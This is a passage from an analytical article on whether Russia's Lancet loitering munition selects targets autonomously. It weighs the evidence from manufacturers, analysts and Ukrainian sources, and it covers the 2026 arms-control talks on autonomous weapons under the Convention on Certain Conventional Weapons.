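- Alexander Kott, former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, said the analysis looked "about right". He had seen no independent confirmation, however, and doubted that "one can even exist".

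Their agreement adds only limited support, because all three were reacting to Hambling's reading of the same videos, and Bendett had already spoken to Hambling for the article. Pettyjohn and Bendett had general reasons to distrust the advertising, but none of the three offered new evidence that ZALA had withdrawn anything.

Kott's doubt about confirmation is justified for videos. Breaking Defense explained that checking Hambling's theory would require Russian military documents or the drone's code. Investigators do sometimes obtain code, however. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable, unencrypted object-recognition software on an Nvidia module in the wreck of another Russian drone. Nobody has announced a similar find from a Lancet. A Lancet's code would show whether it could attack without approval, but showing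 that one had done so might require the settings or logs from a particular flight.

### Vehicle names and a change of mind

ZALA either replaced the faulty software within weeks of the supposed recall or never withdrew it. By the start of March 2024, Lancet videos displayed the type of vehicle in place of the earlier lock message. SOFX's *Advancements in Autonomous Warfare Show Russian Kamikaze Drone Targeting with AI* mentions labels for the 2S1 Gvozdika, a Soviet-designed self-propelled gun, and the Leopard 2 tank.

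The labels are the best visible evidence that the Lancet has used automatic target recognition. A simple tracker can follow a vehicle without identifying it, but software that displays "Leopard 2" on the screen has presumably compared the vehicle with examples of several types. An operator may have entered the name, but there seems to be little reason to do so during a dive.

SOFX suggested that the change might help the drone select and engage targets without direct human intervention. But according to the same article, scout drones still spotted the target first and the crew then directed the Lancet to it, so a person had picked out the vehicle before the software identified it.

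Hambling later changed his mind about the lock, writing in March 2025 that its problems "now seem to have been solved" and that crews used it in about a third of attacks (Euromaidan Press, *Forbes*, 2025). If he counted published videos, the true share could be higher or lower. Even so, operators were apparently still steering most Lancets by hand, or at least without a visible lock, more than a year after Russian channels announced automatic operation.

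Three months later Stepanenko, writing for the Institute for the Study of War, classed the Lancet-3 as a machine vision drone rather than a fully AI-enabled one. By machine vision she meant software that stores an image of a target and locks on to that target, even if it moves. She argued that such drones still need a person to tell targets apart. She based this on the reported faults in the lock, the debris video and the experts' doubts. She also noted that the footage did not show Lancets going after camouflaged targets.

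Her evidence on the Lancet's performance ends in February 2024, just before the vehicle names appeared, so she may have underestimated how well the later versions recognise targets. Her point about dependence on a person holds up better, because the names do not show that the software decided on any attack.

### The versions of 2025 and 2026

On 23 March 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis of 62 electronic components from newer Lancets and a smaller Russian munition, the Scalpel. The agency said that an operator guides both drones in real time, but that Russia was trying to add autonomous features to the Lancet with AI modules built around Nvidia's Jetson.

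English versions of the statement translate an important word as either "guidance" or "targeting". Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones* (2026) has "autonomous guidance elements", which could mean no more than target lock. ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) has "elements of autonomous targeting", which sounds closer to target selection. Euromaidan Press' *GUR* also uses "guidance" and adds that Russia appeared to be testing navigation by terrain images on the Lancet. That would help the drone fly independently but would not affect who chooses the target.

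Ukrainian intelligence says an operator guides the Lancet in real time. Its statement is more convincing because it has access to wreckage and strong reasons to draw attention to Russian AI weapons, including its desire for tighter controls on Western chips. But the statement is general and does not rule out trials or occasional exceptions.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, published the most detailed outside assessment a month later, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). It draws on Russian publications, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Bondar reports that ZALA has given the Lancet better sensors and apparently retrained its neural networks on more and better images. The upgraded drone can reportedly aim for a vulnerable part of a vehicle and not just its centre.

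Bondar also found an interview in which a Lancet operator said he can switch on an aid called "Ira" in the last phase of an attack. He said it "takes over and does the job", even against fast armoured vehicles. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA advertised for its civilian drones. On those drones, it looks for faults in energy infrastructure or the edges of a flood, marks what it finds in the video and sends an alert to the ground station.

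Inferring the Lancet's abilities from civilian software was sound, although the same kind of inference had started the confusion over the Kub. A Lancet operator had named the software, IRRA, and ZALA confirmed in June 2026 that the Lancet carries it, Lenta.ru reported. The operator said he turns it on during an attack that is already under way, so it performs target lock and perhaps some recognition.

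Bondar was more sceptical about a publicised strike on a fast-moving Magura V7, a Ukrainian uncrewed boat. Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS that the Lancet's manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's and would be hard to explain if an algorithm had been flying it. They too were judging from a video, although a flight path is better evidence of who is steering than a box on the screen.

She concluded that the Lancet works within a "human-in-the-loop" system, in which the ground station selects the target. AI can play a decisive part once the attack has begun, but the Lancet mainly carries out a decision that people have already made. She judged another Russian drone, the V2U, to be probably fully autonomous, partly because Ukrainian technicians found no equipment in it that would let an operator control it. The Lancet does have a control link, so that argument does not apply to it.

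### Could it have selected a target anyway?

There is a serious case that the Lancet has attacked autonomously in combat. ZALA's founder said in 2023 that, in combat experiments, earlier Lancets had attacked without human participation after people had set only the area and the type of target. The processor is powerful enough for this, and the vehicle names suggest that the software can tell a tank from a gun. Ukrainian jamming also gives Russia a strong motive to remove the operator. A Lancet without a radio link sends back no video, so convincing footage would probably be lacking even if such attacks had happened.

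The most recent support for claims of autonomy is a video of a strike by Russia's 42nd Motor Rifle Division in August 2026. According to Lenta.ru, the screen shows the software recognising and locking on to targets. Military Chronicles (in Russian, "Военная хроника") inferred from the video that the drone classifies objects as suitable for attack. The same channel had announced automatic operation in October 2023. Even if the channel is right this time, the drone could classify an object as suitable for attack without deciding to attack it. Two months earlier, ZALA had said that IRRA marks potential targets and that the operator then confirms one.

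ZALA's explanation is the main reason to doubt that Lancets routinely select their own targets. The company profits from a reputation for advanced AI and was describing the system's strengths to a state news agency, so it had little reason to invent a human approval step. Accounts from the front are consistent with the explanation. Zvezda reported that in the Kharkiv strike that the Russian defence ministry credited to AI, the operator had followed the vehicle before the system locked on. The operator who spoke to Vesti.ru that August described guiding Lancets all the way down.

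The experiments the founder described may well have taken place, but he gave no date, place or target that anyone could check. The October 2023 strikes have known dates and targets, and in the one whose video has a step-by-step description, the operator framed the launcher first.

The nearest thing to a documented case may be the debris video of January 2024, in which a Lancet hit something no person had chosen. This happened because its target lock failed, not because its software had compared possible targets. A newer Lancet could make a more dangerous mistake. If it lost both its radio link and its lock, its vehicle-recognition software might select a different vehicle nearby, and nobody could approve or stop the attack. In its June statement, ZALA promises that a Lancet can finish an attack after losing contact, but does not explain what the Lancet does if it also loses the target.

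## What does the Lancet contribute to the debate over AI-enabled weapons?

The Lancet matters to the debate over AI-enabled weapons mainly as an example of a weapon that outsiders cannot confidently classify, because they cannot check how much its software decided in a given strike. Analysts have used the Lancet and similar drones to argue about how far to believe arms makers, how much an operator's approval matters, and whether jamming will lead armies to stop requiring that approval.

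### Believing the manufacturer

Allen objected in 2022 to the reports about the Kub partly because of how journalists used press releases. He considered a maker's claim weak evidence that a weapon has an ability, but took it as fairly good evidence against the ability if the maker never mentioned it. Kalashnikov was promoting the Kub heavily and had talked openly about wanting a "fully automated combat module", so Allen thought it would be odd for the company to add AI targeting to the Kub and not mention it.

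Pettyjohn likewise warns that Russian industry promises more than its weapons deliver. If journalists repeat such promises as fact, readers will think that armies already use autonomous weapons widely, and a government that believes its enemy has them may hurry to build its own.

This scepticism can make analysts slow to recognise new capabilities. Target lock appeared in Lancet videos about three months after Zakharov's television interview in July 2023, and vehicle names followed in March 2024. Anyone who dismissed the interview as advertising would have missed the direction of ZALA's development, even though they would have been right, as far as anyone can tell, that Lancets were not routinely choosing their own targets.

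Allen allowed for this. He thought Russia had the intent and probably the means to deploy autonomous weapons, because doing so takes "only a willingness to delegate decisions and freedom to military machines". A company's claims are therefore better evidence of what it is working on than of what its drones already do. His inference from a company's silence is also weaker in wartime, when the company may have good reasons to keep a new function secret.

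### Approving what the screen shows

Bode and Watts argue that a person can approve every strike and still have little real control. This concerns them more than whether a weapon counts as autonomous.

Most makers of loitering munitions advertise a system that designates a target, an operator who authorises the attack, and a two-way link that lets the operator watch and call it off. Bode and Watts accept that such a weapon does not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons, since a person authorises the use of force. But control can still become, in their words, "more nominal than meaningful", because the operator has to judge the situation largely from what the machine presents. If the software has already boxed and labelled a vehicle, the operator needs a reason to disagree, and may have only a small, shaky picture to judge from.

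The operator may also have little time to correct a mistake. If a wrong label appeared when a Lancet was a kilometre from its target and diving at 300 km/h, the operator would have 12 seconds to notice the error and steer away.

Bode and Watts collected public information on the automated functions of 24 loitering munitions, acquired by at least 16 states, to see how far this process had gone. They also studied how armies had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They found that armies appeared to be using the munitions against people and a growing variety of objects, sometimes in cities. As the munitions fly farther and stay up longer, it becomes harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force. Bode and Watts argue that by using them this way, armies have set precedents for how little human control is acceptable, without open debate.

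The study's main weakness is that it relies on public sources, which contain much more about how a weapon is designed than about how operators use it. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the lack of data fundamentally limits what anyone can know about the quality of human control. Nobody has published how often Lancet operators reject the software's suggestions.

The Lancet seems to allow more control than unguided artillery does. A gunner who fires unguided shells at map coordinates may never see the target, while a Lancet operator can watch it on video before the software locks on. The argument therefore applies better to target recognition, where the software's label can influence what the operator believes is there, than to target lock, which keeps the weapon on something the operator has already examined.

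### Jamming and the operator

Allen also predicted that both sides would deploy more jammers and that Russia would want more autonomy in its drones as remote control became harder. Target lock helps only after an operator has chosen a target, so autonomous target selection becomes more attractive as jamming covers more area.

Bondar believes that Russia has already responded in this way. She writes that jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy losses of equipment have pushed it beyond remote control, towards drones that navigate and select targets without outside communication. Ukraine is under similar pressure, and Smith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that it has to move quickly towards systems that can keep pace because its enemy is larger and jams heavily.

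Jamming gives both armies a reason to remove the operator, but so far it has not forced them to do so with every drone. According to the Ukrainian intelligence statement of March 2026, an operator still guided the Lancet in real time after almost four years of use in Ukraine. ZALA credits the Lancet's longest-range hits to a better radio link. Armies can also connect a small drone to its operator by fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect, although the cable limits the drone's range. Ukraine has a further reason for caution because, as Smith points out, the civilians its drones kill by mistake are mostly Ukrainians.

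### The V2U and "Terminator mode"

The evidence for autonomous target selection is stronger for the V2U, another expendable Russian drone, than for the Lancet. Bondar judges that Russia has "likely" used the V2U in combat as a fully autonomous system, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian technicians found no control equipment in intercepted V2Us, but they did find enough computing power to run recognition and decision software.

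Bondar's case depends on the V2U's behavior as well as its missing radio, because a missile that flies to preset coordinates does not need a radio either. The V2U flies where jamming would defeat a remotely controlled drone, appears to select targets independently, and coordinates with others in a group by means of visual markings. Observers have to infer the target selection from outside, and the analysis comes from a country at war with Russia, so "likely" is appropriate. Still, this is much better evidence of autonomy than a powerful processor in a Lancet, because the Lancet's software might wait for an operator's approval, which a V2U without a radio could not receive.

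The Ukrainian case depends on testimony. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist ran an article headlined *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke to the magazine at a press event at Ukraine's embassy in London. He described a single test about two years earlier that did not involve his current company.

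According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, the test used ten quadcopters programmed to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes. They then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked whatever it found. Smith adds that the drones had no connection to anyone once this mode began, so nobody could watch or veto an attack. Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and that the Ukrainians concluded from this that the test had worked.

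Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, and treats it as unconfirmed. That caution is sensible because there is no video of the attacks, and soldiers there could have died in other ways before the piloted drones arrived. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so Allen's warning about manufacturers applies to him too.

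But his account is far more specific than Zakharov's description of "combat experiments" with the Lancet. It gives an approximate date, a number of drones, a flight plan and a result. If it is accurate, no operator could have approved the individual targets. Ukraine officially restricts such targeting. Tom's Hardware reports that the country bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, though officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

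Comparable evidence for the Lancet would be a wreck with no control link, or a participant's account of a specific attack that no person could have approved.

### A rule that depends on a software setting

The uncertainty about the Lancet is a practical problem for anyone drafting a treaty. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

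A rule on autonomous weapons could cover any weapon that can attack without human approval, or only one that armies use that way. Suppose the Lancet's software includes a mode for such attacks, but crews always leave it off. The first rule would cover that Lancet, but the second would not until a crew switched the mode on. Inspectors would need the code to enforce the first rule and flight records to enforce the second. Even if they found no such mode, ZALA could add one later in a software update.

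Even a state that obeyed the rule might refuse to disclose its software, because an enemy could use the code to deceive the weapon. Investigators can learn a good deal from wreckage, as they did with the V2U, but this method works best when a drone lacks the equipment for human control.

Some of Bode and Watts's proposals would be easier to check. They want to limit how long and over how large an area such munitions can operate, ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, and keep loitering munitions that function as autonomous weapons out of populated areas. Outsiders can often establish where a drone struck and what it hit. However, if a ban applies only when the munition is working autonomously, a government can still say that an operator approved the strike. Limits that applied whether a person or the munition selected the target would avoid that dispute, but they would also restrict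 ordinary remote-controlled drones, and armies would resist them more strongly.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is particularly worried about autonomous weapons aimed at people. In a working paper for the expert group, ICRC (2026) warned that they could endanger wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. A ban on such weapons would do little to restrict the Lancet, which Russia uses mainly against guns and vehicles.

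### Russia's position and its critics

In a June 2026 working paper on military AI for the United Nations, the Russian Federation (2026) argued that states have not yet agreed on basic terms, including "AI" itself, so discussing restrictions and prohibitions "would be premature". It said that humanitarian law already applies and that AI can help armies comply with it by improving accuracy and reducing human error. RT reported that in November the foreign ministry official Konstantin Vorontsov told the state agency RIA Novosti that Russia did not agree that it was time for restrictions on autonomous weapons beyond existing law.

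Russia accepts that people should keep control, but it says in its paper that states decide for themselves how to do so, and that control is "not necessarily ensured exclusively through direct control". The methods it accepts include limiting the types of target, the duration of the operation and the area it covers. The Lancet trials that Zakharov described in 2023 would fit that list, so the same Lancet could be an autonomous weapon under the American definition and still be under human control by Russia's standard.

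Russia's positions in the paper would also make verification harder. International law requires states to review new weapons, but Russia notes that it does not oblige them to share the results, and it wants any exchange of information to be voluntary. Russia also calls it "inappropriate" to bring concepts such as reliability, explainability and traceability into the discussions, arguing that they are subjective and not legal terms. Yet the paper lists greater reliability as a way to maintain human control. Without some form of traceability, nobody could establish afterwards whether an operator had approved a Lancet's target.

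The ICRC replies that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, responds to Russia with evidence from the battlefield. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), he writes that Lancets, small piloted drones and long-range Shaheds frequently strike homes, civilian vehicles, hospitals and schools. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than the year before.

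These figures are strong evidence against Russia's claim that its drones protect civilians. They are weaker evidence about autonomy, since they do not separate out the Lancet and people steer most of the drones Mako discusses. Mako also notes that Russian forces have deliberately hunted civilians with fibre-optic drones, which give operators reliable real-time control, so human control does not protect civilians from an operator who wants to kill them.

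### The Geneva talks of 2026

The UN talks were about autonomous weapons in general, and Russia's working paper does not mention the Lancet. Like Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules and considered existing law sufficient.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the report heavily watered down. The decision on whether to negotiate a treaty then passed to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

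The conference chair proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol, and a clear majority supported the idea. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and several other countries wanted a protocol within one year, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, describes how the text was cut back in closed meetings on the final night. The protocol first became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal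 status it left open. Kommersant reports that this put the question off until 2028.

Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia or the United States can block a binding text, or any clause that would let outsiders examine a weapon's software. Løvold concludes that governments that want rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could adopt a treaty there over Russia's objections, but unless Russia joined, it would not legally limit how Russian crews use the Lancet.
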